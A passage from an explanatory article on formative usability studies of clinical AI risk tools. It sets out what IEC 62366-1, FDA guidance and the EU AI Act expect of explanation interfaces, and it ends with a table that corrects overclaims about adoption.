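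The project ended in 2024. Halmstad University's *AI model identifies heart failure patients at risk* (2025) reports that clinicians in small user tests found the prototype clear and generally trustworthy. They particularly liked the risk factors and wanted to click on them for more detail. The article gives no results from the crossover experiment and states that the tool has not been implemented clinically. A favorable formative study, even one with a sensible plan, may therefore not lead to adoption.

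### What regulators accept formative studies for

Regulators mainly use formative studies as evidence of how a manufacturer developed a safe interface. IEC 62366-1, the international standard for the usability engineering of medical devices (2015, amended 2020), requires manufacturers to identify situations in which a use error could cause harm, evaluate the interface during development (formative evaluation), and test the finished interface (summative evaluation). A formative report can show that a manufacturer looked for such errors and acted on them. The standard covers usability only as it relates to safety, so a device can comply even if clinicians do not want to use it.

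FDA's human factors guidance similarly treats formative results as support for the design that goes into validation testing. Neither document calls for evidence from manufacturers that clinicians still use the device a year later.

US law exempts clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions, which FDA explains in guidance revised in January 2026. Explanations matter for one of these conditions, that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software. A formative study can show whether clinicians find and understand that basis.

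A good explanation is not enough for the exemption, though. Software that analyzes medical images does not qualify. FDA also considers clinicians making time-critical decisions unlikely to have time for an independent review, so the woman's display, which raises an alert about intensive care within 24 hours, would probably count as a device.

In the European Union, Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act are relevant to explanation interfaces for high-risk systems. Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for the organizations and professionals using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible for oversight must be able to understand a system's limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stay aware of the tendency to rely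 on it too much.

Adding a SHAP chart does not automatically satisfy these requirements. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* discusses Article 13 through the example of a doctor who receives SHAP values with a heart disease prediction. A plot of the values for many patients gives the doctor a fuller picture than a single patient's bar, but the doctor may still wrongly conclude that age's contribution always rises as patients get older. Comprehension tasks can reveal this misreading, and tests with planted errors can show whether clinicians can override the system. Both are useful evidence for a manufacturer's file, but neither proves compliance.

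As adopted in 2024, the Act was to apply these requirements from August 2, 2027, to AI in medical devices that need assessment by an outside body. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2, 2028, at the latest. Both dates are still in the future, and manufacturers should check the current legal text for the date that applies to their product.

### Sentences that claim too much

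*Human-Centered Design and Iterative Refinement of Tools and Methods* (France, Nath and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that estimates a cancer outpatient's risk of an emergency visit, hospital admission or major treatment change within seven days. Seven clinicians reviewed two patient vignettes in a prototype and gave it an average System Usability Scale score of 76. The researchers conclude that the system is feasible and that future research needs to evaluate its adoption and effectiveness.

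The overclaims below are invented, and the corrections use results from the studies in this section.

| Overclaim | Corrected sentence |
|---|---|
| "Clinicians are ready to adopt the cancer risk system." | Seven clinicians gave a prototype an average usability score of 76 after reviewing two vignettes. They did not use it to care for patients. |
| "Hospital staff have embraced the delirium predictor." | Seven months after launch, 13 of 47 questionnaire respondents said that they used it regularly. |
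| "Doctors regularly consult the COVID-19 model's explanations." | Staff opened a patient summary that included the model's score 3,374 times in three weeks. Nobody measured whether they read an explanation. |
| "Clinicians stop needing explanations once they know a tool." | Fourteen intensive care clinicians discussed a prototype in single interviews, and the researchers inferred that explanations would matter less over time. |
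| "The heart failure tool prevents readmissions." | Clinicians in small tests found the prototype clear. As of December 2025 it was not in clinical use, so its effect on readmissions is unknown. |
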